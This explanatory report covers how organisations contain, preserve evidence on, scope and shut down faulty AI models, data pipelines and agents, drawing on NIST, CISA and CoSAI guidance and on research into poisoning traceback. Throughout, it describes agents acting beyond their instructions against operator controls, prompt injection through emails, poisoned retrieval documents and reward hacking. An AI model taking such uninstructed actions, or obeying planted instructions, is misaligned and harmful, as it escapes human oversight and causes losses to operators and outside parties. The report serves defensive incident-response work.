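# Containing and isolating faulty AI models, data pipelines and agents

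## What containment means when an AI system is at fault

In computer security, containment means stopping a known fault from doing more harm or reaching more systems before anyone has removed its cause. In AI, the fault is a defect or compromise in a model, in its data or software, or in the permissions of an agent (a model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps). Developers and operators of AI systems borrow most of their containment methods from the security teams that deal with break-ins and failures in ordinary computer networks.

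Containment comes before diagnosis. Suppose a company uses an agent to read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices, with instructions to pay only suppliers on an approved list. An accountant finds that the agent has sent eleven payments to an account that doesn't belong to anyone on the list. A fraudster may have hidden an instruction in an email, someone may have altered a supplier record that the agent consults, or the model's developer may have released a new version last week that follows the company's instructions less reliably. Each cause calls for a different repair, and identifying the right one could take days, while the agent pays another invoice every few minutes. Blocking the agent's access to the bank stops the payments whatever the cause, though some invoices will be paid late.

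Robert Saul, who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents, recommends working out this trade-off in advance by drawing up a decision tree for each AI system (Saul, 2026). The tree starts from two questions: what can operators isolate without breaking production, and what harm would result from doing nothing? The second question matters more for AI than for most software because AI systems act so quickly. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates it.

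Blocking the bank access is containment. Eradication is removing the cause, such as by deleting the fraudulent email, correcting the supplier record or replacing the model version. Recovery is returning the agent to normal use. Eradication requires a diagnosis, and recovery requires some assurance that the diagnosis was right. Containment requires only a working idea of the fault's reach, which is everything the fault has affected or could still affect, including systems, data, users and outside parties. Reach is easy to underestimate. If the agent has also been emailing the wrong account number to the company's customers, they will keep sending money to the wrong place after the bank access is blocked. The time to contain runs from the discovery of a fault until it can do no further harm, so in this case it would not end with the block.

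### The incident response cycle

The standard American reference on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical guidance. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, Revision 3. It replaced a 2012 edition that described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were relatively rare at that time, and teams usually finished dealing with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

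The 2025 edition therefore replaces the circle with six functions that run continuously. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response, and the old phase of containment, eradication and recovery falls under Respond and Recover. Teams pass on lessons as they learn them, without waiting for the incident to close.

The document gives few instructions on how to contain anything because, Nelson and colleagues explain, such details change too often and vary too much between technologies for one publication to cover. They ask organisations to write policies that cover, among other things, who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. They define an incident as an event that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law or a security policy, and all seven of their examples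 involve an attacker. An agent that pays the wrong account because of a bad model update might come under the policy clause, but it is unlike any of the seven examples.

### Models, data pipelines and agents

In the NIST (2026) programme for a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, Saul wrote that every phase of the older cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline, an inference endpoint or an autonomous agent. An inference endpoint is the address where a model receives requests, so it belongs with the model. That leaves models, training pipelines and agents as the three kinds of target that responders may have to isolate.

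A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and returning to an earlier checkpoint is a rollback. The word "checkpoint" also covers a saved copy of an agent's state. Running the trained model to produce output is inference. A popular model runs on many machines at once, each with its own copy of the weights, so withdrawing a faulty model means dealing with all of those copies.

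A data pipeline collects, filters and delivers the data that a model uses. Some of that data is used in training, where its influence spreads through the weights, so deleting a bad file afterwards does not change the trained model. Other data goes into a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents. Software searches the index and gives the model relevant passages while it answers. A bad document in the index does damage only when a search returns it, and removing it stops later searches from finding it. Poisoning is the corruption of either kind of data, or of an agent's memory, so that a model misbehaves. Responders who suspect poisoning will often want to quarantine the material, which means keeping it intact for study where no system in use can read it.

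An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to search the web, run a program or make a payment. To use somebody else's system through a tool, the agent needs a credential, which is a key, token or account that the other system accepts. Revocation makes that system stop accepting the credential. In the invoice case, if the company only switched off the harness, the bank would still accept the token, and any other person or program with a copy could keep using it.

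### Where AI faults differ from ordinary ones

Much of ordinary incident response consists of finding an intruder and shutting him out, but an AI fault may not involve one. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* that AI incidents be sorted into two groups. In the first, someone attacks the AI, for example by stealing a model, poisoning its data or planting instructions in text that it will read (prompt injection). In the second, harm comes from the use or failure of an AI system whose security nobody has broken. This group includes criminal misuse and malfunctions such as invented facts, operational failures in critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, where a system scores well on its target by unintended means. Porter expects the second group to dominate. He predicted that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal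 breaches of company policy, including misguided AI behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks. TechTarget's account gives no data to support this figure, so it is better read as an analyst's expectation than as a measurement.

A faulty agent also tends to hold valid credentials, because its operator issued them, so the eleven payments look like any others to the bank. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* notes that an agent can exceed its task while every system it touches registers normal activity, since standard alarms respond to volume, speed and known attack patterns. The agent's valid access also makes it harder to isolate. Security teams often start by disconnecting an infected machine from the network, but isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many tools and connected services, according to workshop participants cited by ExecutiveGov,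 a news site on US government business. The participants wanted containment to be based on the agent's permissions instead.

An AI system's failures can also be hard to reproduce. An engineer with an ordinary bug tries to reproduce it, changes the code, and checks that the bug is gone. But language models usually choose words partly at random, and each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the same request can lead to different actions the second time. ExecutiveGov reports that participants named this as an obstacle to investigation. It also makes containment harder, because ten clean runs after a fix are weak evidence that it worked if the fault originally appeared only once in five hundred runs.

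All this makes the original record more valuable, but the useful parts are in unfamiliar places. A server log shows that a payment went out, but not which email the agent had just read. SC Media lists six things that responders need: the prompt and its context, the tools available, the log of actions and decisions, the record of who delegated what authority, the outputs and where they went, and a snapshot of the configuration. Responders also need the agent's stored memory, since it can carry an instruction from one task into the next.

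Much ordinary security practice still applies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, opens with familiar measures: giving each system the least access it needs, managing credentials, keeping clean copies to restore from, and rehearsing the response. SC Media similarly argues that the tools a company already uses to track identities and monitor its machines remain the foundation, and that a separate monitoring system for agents tends to produce "a second console nobody watches". In the invoice case, the most useful first step, revoking the bank token, requires no special knowledge of AI.

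### The guidance written for AI

The earliest of the three main documents is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, dated 27 October 2025, from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. It is written for security chiefs, engineers and compliance staff, among others, and leaves general incident response to existing guidance. It gives AI equivalents for each function in the NIST cycle. Under Respond, which it pairs with containment and eradication, it suggests replacing the model with a safe earlier version, limiting the rate of requests and revoking leaked keys. Under Recover, it suggests retraining from trusted versions and testing the result before full release. The framework counts gradual loss of accuracy and biased decisions as AI incidents, but all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or false entries planted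 in an agent's memory. It therefore offers a team whose agent has failed without being attacked a vocabulary and a general workflow, but less detailed procedure.

The joint publication of NIST, NSA and CISA followed on 16 October 2026. It contains ten practices in five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors.
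- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence; shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public.

Eradication is not a separate practice. The lawyer Frances Green's summary in the National Law Review lists rebuilding compromised environments under shutdown and patching the weaknesses an agent exploited under recovery.

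NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, described the target more narrowly as above all "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the practices the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. Green expects them to be used to judge whether a company acted reasonably, although the agencies stated that they were not offering legal guidance.

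"SI" in these titles and quotations stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directed US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. The term does not indicate how capable a system is.

The third document is Internal Report 8621, which NIST announced on 2 November 2026 in *Workshop on SI Incident Management*. It records what more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere said at the May workshop, so it is evidence of practitioners' concerns, not of what works. The report concludes that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, as quoted by the government technology site MeriTalk. NIST therefore plans to revise Special Publication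 800-61, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines. For now, a company whose deployed agent malfunctions with no attacker involved has to assemble its procedure from documents written mainly for other situations.

### The "control incident" and the unknown cause

NIST, NSA and CISA built their ten practices around a new term, the SI control incident. It occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of a task or keep humans in oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit. The harm need not involve computers, and the agencies mention unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised movement of physical machinery. A near-miss is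 an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers.

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page, or if somebody deliberately built a backdoor into the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

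In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, called this exclusion a blind spot for companies that could become victims. He complained that the document is addressed only to laboratories, although about half of the incidents they disclosed between July and October 2026 reached outside parties. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and laboratories should notify those parties under the practices. But his complaint is partly justified, because the practices include little guidance on what a victim should do next.

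A more basic difficulty is that responders seldom know the cause when they have to act. The eleven payments are a cybersecurity incident if a hidden instruction in an email caused them, and a control incident if the agent disregarded the approved list on its own. On the first morning, nobody can tell which. *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (Legal 500, 2026) observes that AI shortens the time for response and complicates attribution, which makes an early answer even less likely. The causes can also be mixed, since an agent might start from an attacker's instruction and then go well beyond it.

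Knowing whether an attacker caused the behaviour is still useful after containment. Investigators who find an attacker's hidden text look for its author and for other systems that read it, whereas an agent that departed from its task unprompted gives them reason to suspect every similar agent. Agencies that collect reports from many companies also need those companies to use the same definitions for each category. But a company can use the agencies' shutdown measures based on observed behaviour alone, and the definition doesn't require it to establish the cause first.

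Green expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. It would be dangerous for a company to use "control incident" as the trigger for shutting an agent down, because the shutdown would have to wait for an investigation into who, if anyone, instructed the agent. The accountant could have immediately applied a trigger such as "any payment to an account not on the approved list".

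## Preserving evidence and finding how far a fault reaches

Once the company in the invoice case has blocked its agent's access to the bank, its engineers should copy everything relevant before they start repairs. Clearing the agent's memory, deleting the suspicious emails or going back to last week's model version could destroy the only record of what went wrong. That record may also be the only way to find out how far the fault reaches, including which other suppliers, customers and systems the agent dealt with.

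### What to save

The fifth of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is about preserving evidence. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want operators to keep model weights, intermediate checkpoints, the agent's working environments, network logs, and any actions or tool calls the system rejected. The Vanguard USA reports that this covers training, evaluation and deployment environments. Operators need to keep only what the investigation requires.

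A company that rents a model over the internet can't copy the weights, but it can record the exact version and ask the developer to keep it. A label such as "latest" isn't precise enough, because the developer may later attach it to different weights. The company should also save the harness as it was running at the time, including the standing instructions to the model, the tool definitions, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. An edit to any of these can change how an agent behaves even if the model stays the same.

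CoSAI recommends logging prompts, outputs and the agent's actions, along with the time of each interaction, the user or machine account responsible, the model version and the retrieved documents. Each entry should also carry a trace ID, a label shared by all the entries for one job, so that investigators can follow the job across systems. CoSAI wants the output saved word for word, since a rerun may not reproduce it. The text of retrieved documents should also be saved, because a link may later lead to a different version. If the invoice agent consulted a supplier record on Monday and someone corrected the record on Tuesday, a saved link would take investigators to the corrected text instead of the text the agent used.

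Rejected tool calls can show that a fault began earlier than it first appeared, but they are easy to overlook because they did no harm. Suppose the agent's first successful payment to the unknown account was on 9 March, but the bank had refused an earlier attempt on 3 March because of a daily limit. The fault then began at least six days before the first successful payment.

Some of this evidence has to come from logs that the agent cannot alter. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends relying on the log of the system that received the agent's request, storing that log where the agent cannot access it, and treating the agent's own account as a claim to check. In the invoice case, the bank's list of payments is better evidence than the agent's summary of its work.

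Investigators will often use AI to read the evidence, since 40 agents can produce more text in a week than a team can read. CoSAI points out that an attacker can target the analysis tool too. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an email to the invoice agent, the instruction is still in the saved copy, and an AI tool summarising the emails will read it. CoSAI suggests running such tools in an isolated environment. NIST, NSA and CISA add that humans should verify the key facts, and that any model used for cross-checking should come from a different family from the model under investigation.

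#### How long to keep it

Responders can preserve only what somebody recorded. Saul's *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* describes customers who had no logs of prompts and outputs, no history of model versions and no record of their agents' decisions when an incident began. He advises companies to keep logs for at least as long as they usually take to detect a problem, starting with the systems that matter most to the business.

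Incidents can take months to detect, confirm or report. In TechRadar's three examples from 2026, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that the federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. CISA's August 2026 guidance for federal agencies would therefore have covered all three delays. Older logs can move to cheaper storage, while those needed as evidence may require storage that nobody can edit. CISA also warns against keeping only summaries, which often lack the details investigators need.

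Keeping everything for a year can conflict with privacy rules, which may require a company to delete the personal information that prompts often contain. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence preservation with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident. CoSAI accepts that storage is finite and recommends setting retention goals when designing the system. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, which could lead to an update of its log-management guidance.

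### When saving evidence conflicts with stopping harm

CoSAI's framework tells responders to make forensic copies before containment. Following this literally would be a mistake with the invoice agent, which could make several more payments while responders copied its files. The framework also suggests resetting a faulty system's memory and purging its conversation history, which would destroy some of the most useful evidence if nobody had copied it first.

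Responders can usually avoid the conflict by choosing the order of their actions. Revoking the bank token stops the payments without erasing anything. The team can then pause the agent and copy its state before resetting or deleting anything. It makes sense to start with whatever will disappear soonest, such as the agent's current session, temporary files and memory. The team can copy the weights later, since ordinary inference doesn't change them and the developer probably already has a copy. If training is still running, the team can pause it and save a checkpoint.

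Sometimes a team can't preserve all the evidence without letting the harm continue. Suppose an agent controls the cooling in a warehouse full of vaccines and has begun raising the temperature. If the only quick way to stop it is to cut power to its computer, the team should do so, even though this erases the computer's working memory. Stopping the harm should come first whenever the harm is serious or hard to reverse and every way of saving the evidence would let it continue. The team should then record what it lost, when, and who made the decision, so that investigators don't mistake the gap in the evidence for inactivity. If the harm is minor, as when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, the system can run for another ten minutes while somebody copies its state.

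Leaving a fault running to learn more about it is harder to justify. Security teams sometimes watch an intruder before shutting him out, to learn what he wants. With an agent that acts every few minutes, they can learn much of this by running a saved copy in an isolated environment, where its actions affect nobody.

### How to work out the reach

Once the evidence is safe, responders can begin scoping, which means finding out how far the fault reaches. They first determine the earliest time the fault could have begun. This may be well before the first visible harm, because a bad document can sit in an index for weeks before a search returns it. If nobody can establish when the fault began, it is safest to start from the last time the team has good evidence that the system was sound, such as when it passed a test.

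The team next traces the faulty item's lineage, the record of which data, models and settings went into it. If the item is a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular task), the fault may lie in the original model or in the data used for the extra training. The team also has to list the item's descendants, the models, datasets, indexes and agents made from it, because they may have inherited the fault. If the fault came from a dataset, every other model trained on that dataset may also be faulty.

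When an agent rewrites its own memory or procedures, it becomes harder to find everything a fault has affected. An agent might read a false statement in an email, save a summary of it, and a week later turn the summary into a rule that it follows on every job. A search for the email's wording would find neither the summary nor the rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends tracing a single influence through each change of form. In 683 papers, the review found little evidence on how to repair what an influence has already affected.

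Responders then list everything the faulty item could have touched, whether or not they know that it did. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives a checklist of places where the effects of an attack on an agent can persist: the current session, the retrieval index, the files in the agent's workspace, its access tokens, its memory, other agents, and its software update channel. These places are also worth checking after an accidental fault.

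This step is slow unless the company already has an inventory. Saul has found that incident teams' lists often omit the accounts and keys that AI systems use, so the teams can't tell what a compromised account could reach or how to revoke it. He recommends recording each account's permissions, the business function it supports and a human owner. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted similar records for models, data sources, agents, infrastructure and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

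The team can now sort the items on its lists. Contact is confirmed if a record shows that something used the faulty item or received its output. Contact is possible if it could have happened and no complete record rules it out. The team can clear an item only if reliable records show no contact and cover the whole period since the earliest time the fault could have started. If the logs begin halfway through that period, they can rule out contact only in the second half.

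Finally, responders look for the same fault elsewhere. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend investigating similar agents to see whether they were involved in the incident and whether the same controls failed in them. "Similar" could mean sharing a model version, a harness, a data source or a standard set of permissions. If the team finds another faulty system, it has to repeat the procedure, because that system's fault will have its own start date and the system will have its own descendants.

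### An example: twelve days, seven days of logs

Suppose a travel company buys hotel information from a supplier. On day 0 it receives a batch with the wrong cancellation deadlines for several hundred hotels. On day 12 a customer complains that an AI agent promised her a refund that the hotel then refused, and an engineer traces the promise to the batch.

By then the company has copied the batch into three datasets. It has used two of them to fine-tune two models and loaded the third into a retrieval index. Five applications depend on the models or the index, and those applications run 40 agents, each serving about 50 customers a day. The company keeps agent logs for only seven days, so on day 12 the logs go back to day 5, and nobody can check what the agents told customers on days 0 to 4.

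In the logs, which start on day 5, 12 agents gave customers wrong deadlines. Another 18 gave none, but they were already working on day 0 and may have given wrong deadlines before the logs start. The remaining 10 started on day 6, so the logs cover all their work, and all their answers were correct.

| Item | What the records show | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 datasets | All contain the batch | Affected |
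| 2 fine-tuned models | Training data included the batch | Affected until tests show otherwise |
| 5 applications | All use the models or the index | Affected |
| 12 agents | Wrong deadlines in the logs | Affected; harm confirmed |
| 18 agents | No errors since day 5, no logs before | Affected; earlier harm possible |
| 10 agents | Complete logs, no errors | Past answers cleared, but future answers still at risk |
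| 7,500 conversations on days 0 to 4 | No logs | Possibly affected |

The 30 older agents handled the 7,500 conversations over five days. The 10 newer agents stay on the list because they still rely on a suspect model or index and could give wrong answers in the future. Any of the 40 agents may also have saved a wrong deadline in its memory, and removing the batch would not erase that deadline.

A narrow boundary would include only the 12 agents with errors in their logs, and only the period since day 5. The other 28 agents would keep using the bad data, and the company would miss customers it had already misled. Suppose the 12 agents gave a wrong deadline in 210 of their 4,200 logged conversations, or 5%. At the same rate, they would have misled about 150 more customers in their 3,000 unlogged conversations. Some of those customers would cancel too late and lose their money.

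The rate gives the company only an estimate, so it needs records from another system to identify the customers who may be affected. Its booking system probably keeps records for years and can list everyone with a reservation at one of the affected hotels. The company can send those customers the correct deadlines without knowing exactly what an agent told them.

The widest boundary would include everything the supplier has ever sent and every conversation since day 0. If the company shut down all 40 agents on that basis, about 2,000 customers a day would have to wait for a human. The company might also retrain models that work properly and alarm thousands of customers who never asked about an affected hotel. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. Missing logs can therefore lead to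 costly disruption even if the fault did little harm.

The company can investigate all 40 agents and all 12 days while stopping only the functions that could do further damage. Marking an agent as possibly affected takes almost no effort, so the investigation should err on the side of including too much.

### Missing family records

The travel company could list its datasets and models because it had made them itself and kept records. Responders have a harder job if the faulty model came from a public site or if other people have built on it.

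Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. They drew family trees that connect each model to those made from it. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Of these, 18 were made directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descend from two of those 18. If IBM's model were faulty, a responder who checked only its direct descendants would leave 128 models unchecked.

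The trees are also incomplete. Laufer and colleagues built them from the parent models that uploaders declared, so a descendant whose uploader declared no parent is missing from the right tree. About 67% of the models had a model card, which describes a model's purpose and limits, and roughly 600,000 had none. Documentation also tended to get shorter and more standardised from parent to descendant, so the models furthest from the original may be the hardest to trace.

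Similarly, *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million Hugging Face models in which 96% had at least one critical piece of descriptive information missing or wrong. The figure counts an error in any critical field, so it doesn't show how many models lack a recorded parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reviews work that found no consistent tracking of versions or lineage on Hugging Face, and proposes filling some of the gaps from each model's configuration file. Configuration files mostly describe a model's structure, so they are probably better for identifying its family than its exact parent.

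A company that downloads a model can record where the files came from, the date, and a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them). If the publisher later announces a fault, the company can use this record to check within minutes whether it has the faulty version. It can't do much about other people's copies of the model or the models they have derived from it.

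### Tracing a bad output to its source

Lineage records help a team find where a bad batch of data went. Often, though, a team has only a bad output and needs to find the data that caused it. Researchers have developed tracing methods for this, mostly for deliberate poisoning.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method for tracing a model's error to the training examples that caused it. The method starts from a single misclassification, such as a malicious program that the model labelled as safe. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then looks for groups that did not contribute to the error and removes their influence without fully retraining the model. It repeats this with smaller and smaller groups until only the examples responsible for the error remain.

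Shan and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of poisoning in image recognition and malware detection. More than 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it found 96.8% of the poisoned examples (its recall). But the tests used classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the results may not carry over to large language models. The method also requires the training data and the model's parameters, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

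In federated learning, many participants train a shared model while keeping their own data private. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLForensics, a method that traces a misclassified input to the participants who poisoned the model, so the operator knows whose contributions to investigate.

Retrieval systems are easier to trace because the documents remain separate from the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a tool called RAGForensics for companies that can't see inside the model they use. It works as follows:

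1. A user reports a wrong answer.
2. The tool runs the user's question through the index again and collects the five most relevant documents.
3. A language model examines each document and judges whether it would lead a reader to the wrong answer, regardless of what is true.
4. The tool removes the documents that the model flags and searches again, until it has five that the model considers harmless.

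Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on three collections of questions and documents, with three types of attack and 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified at least 97.4% of documents correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. The 2022 method, which they adapted to retrieval for comparison, did well against one type of attack but missed 29% to 63% of the poisoned documents in the other two.

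The tool can also help show that the documents did not cause the error. If the system still gives the same wrong answer without the flagged documents, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error came from the model itself. They acknowledge that the tool can't trace attacks that produce random wrong answers, because it needs a specific wrong answer to look for. It also examines only the documents retrieved for reported questions. A company that used it would know that those questions were now safe, but other poisoned documents could still affect questions that nobody had asked yet.

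Two methods from 2026 address other weaknesses. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* presents TRACE, which looks for the words in a document that would push the model towards a planted answer. It doesn't need to be given the wrong answer in advance, so a company could use it before any user complains. Its developers report that it detected poisoning better than RAGForensics and took less time per question, but they ran the comparison themselves, using their own reconstruction of the older tool. *Needle-in-RAG* describes RAGCharacter, which finds the passage most responsible for an answer and then the exact characters responsible within it. This would help if someone had inserted one false sentence into a long and otherwise accurate manual.

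All three retrieval tools target documents planted to cause wrong answers, but the travel company's bad hotel records came from a supplier's honest mistake. RAGForensics might still flag them, since it checks whether a document leads to the wrong answer rather than whether it is true, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on deliberate attacks. The company would do better to start with its own record of which documents arrived in the batch, and to use a tracing tool for wrong answers it can't trace to that batch.

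## Choosing how much to stop, and who decides

Once a team has a working list of what a fault may have affected, it has to decide how much to stop. The travel company could take all 40 agents offline, or keep them running and block only their answers about cancellation deadlines. Either option would stop the agents from giving wrong deadlines, but the second would still let customers book rooms.

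Much of the later writing on graded responses goes back to *Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023). They argued that tests before release would miss some dangers and that others would appear later as users found new ways to extend a model, so developers needed ways to restrict a model already in use. Building on an earlier list by Shevlane and colleagues, they described five groups of "deployment corrections": restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Developers can combine these, for instance by letting outside auditors keep fine-tuning a model after withdrawing that option from everyone else.

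The framework covers only models whose developer controls access, usually because the model runs on the developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues consider most of these restrictions unenforceable once the weights are public.

### From slowing a system to shutting it down

The table extends their list to agents and runs roughly from the least disruptive measure to the most.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves exposed | How to undo it |
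|---|---|---|---|
| Limit users or request rates | Harm from blocked users; rapid build-up of harm from the rest | Everyone who still has access, at a slower pace | Unblock users or raise the limit |
| Remove a feature or tool | Harm that depends on that tool | Harm through other tools; wrong answers | Reconnect the tool |
| Read-only operation | Payments, messages and changes to records | Wrong answers that people act on; private data the agent can still read | Restore permission to act |
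| Human approval of each action | Actions a reviewer recognises as wrong | Errors that look normal; mistakes by tired reviewers | Drop the requirement; approved actions stand |
| Substitute model or system | Faults found only in the original | Faults that both share; the substitute's own errors | Send traffic back |
| Pause | New actions, while keeping the agent's state | Actions already under way; work that piles up | Resume and clear the backlog |
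| Full shutdown | Everything the system does | Copies running elsewhere; users who depend on it | Restart, unless someone has deleted the weights or data |

The order depends on the system. Requiring human approval hardly disrupts an agent that makes three payments a day, but it nearly shuts down agents that serve 2,000 customers a day.

A rate limit suits harm that grows with the volume of use, but would achieve little if a single answer could do the damage. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that lets users send many more prompts per hour, which makes a new kind of autonomous agent practical. People then use these agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services, and keeps it in place for several months while tracking down the people responsible.

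Human approval works only if the reviewer can check against an independent source. If someone altered the supplier record in the invoice case, a reviewer who consulted that record would approve the fraudulent payments. A substitute can also fail if it relies on the same bad data as the system it replaces. The travel company could replace both of its fine-tuned models and still give customers wrong deadlines, because the bad batch is also in the retrieval index.

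O'Brien and colleagues distinguish three degrees of shutdown: taking a model off the market, cutting the power to its machines, and destroying the model and its data. A developer can reverse the first two, but destruction is permanent and would also remove evidence.

Restarting a system does not always undo the effects of having stopped it. If a company pauses the agent that cools a vaccine warehouse and nobody takes over, any vaccines that spoil in the meantime are lost, even though the company can resume the agent in a second.

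### Comparing the costs

Suppose a retailer's agent handles refunds, and refunds have tripled since yesterday. The agent may be refunding orders that customers never returned, or a popular product may have a defect. The team puts the probability that the agent is faulty at 0.3, and a faulty agent would cost $100,000 an hour. Shutting the agent down would cost $20,000 an hour in extra staff and lost orders. Having a person approve every refund above $50 would cost $4,000 an hour and prevent 80% of the harm.

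The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the measure plus the probability of a fault multiplied by the harm that remains.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.3 × $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Shut down | $20,000 + 0 | $20,000 |
| Approve large refunds | $4,000 + 0.3 × $20,000 | $10,000 |

The approval step is the cheapest choice here, but the ranking depends on the probability of a fault, *p*. Waiting costs $100,000 × *p* an hour, and approval costs $4,000 + $20,000 × *p*. Approval is cheaper than waiting when *p* is above 0.05, and shutdown is cheaper than approval when *p* is above 0.8. A retailer with no approval step could only wait or shut the agent down, and shutdown would be cheaper when *p* is above 0.2. At 0.3, that retailer would shut the agent down and pay twice as much as one with the approval step ready.

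The result depends heavily on how much harm the partial measure prevents. If approval prevented only half the harm, it would cost $19,000 an hour at a probability of 0.3, and shutdown would be the better choice above 0.32. Teams can rarely determine how much harm a measure prevents during an incident, which is a good reason to test it beforehand.

The team should repeat the comparison as evidence comes in. If an engineer finds a dozen refunds for orders that never shipped, the probability might rise to 0.9. Approval would then cost $22,000 an hour, and the team should shut the agent down, because trying every milder measure first would lose money. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) describes shutdown as a last resort, which is reasonable if it means that developers should seldom need it.

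### Harm that nobody can reverse

This calculation assumes that harm builds up hour by hour until the team acts, but some harm happens all at once. Suppose the refund agent can also send email, and a real fault would carry a 1% chance each hour of sending the whole customer database to a stranger. Requiring approval for large refunds would not prevent this. If there is a 30% chance that the fault is real, the chance of a leak is 0.3% an hour.

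If the retailer values the leak at $1 million, this adds $3,000 an hour to the cost of the approval step, which is still the cheapest choice at $13,000 an hour. At $10 million, the approval step costs $40,000 an hour and shutdown is better. The better choice changes at about $3.3 million, so the decision depends on the dollar value the retailer puts on a leak it can't undo. Customers would bear most of the harm but have no say in that value.

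A leak also leaves the retailer no chance to correct a mistake. If the team underestimates the probability of a refund fault, it can change its mind after an hour, having lost about $100,000. After a leak, better information comes too late to help. O'Brien and colleagues give two more examples: the theft of a model's weights, and an answer that explains how to design a new pathogen, where the damage may be done by the time the user receives the text.

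A better approach is to stop functions that could cause irreversible harm even on weak evidence, and use the cost comparison for the rest. The retailer could remove the agent's email tool immediately, even if it thought a fault unlikely, and continue to process refunds with approval. If nobody can separate the dangerous function from the others, the team should shut down the whole system before investigating, unless its sudden absence would itself cause irreversible harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths, and they want developers and customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

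### Containment that does its own damage

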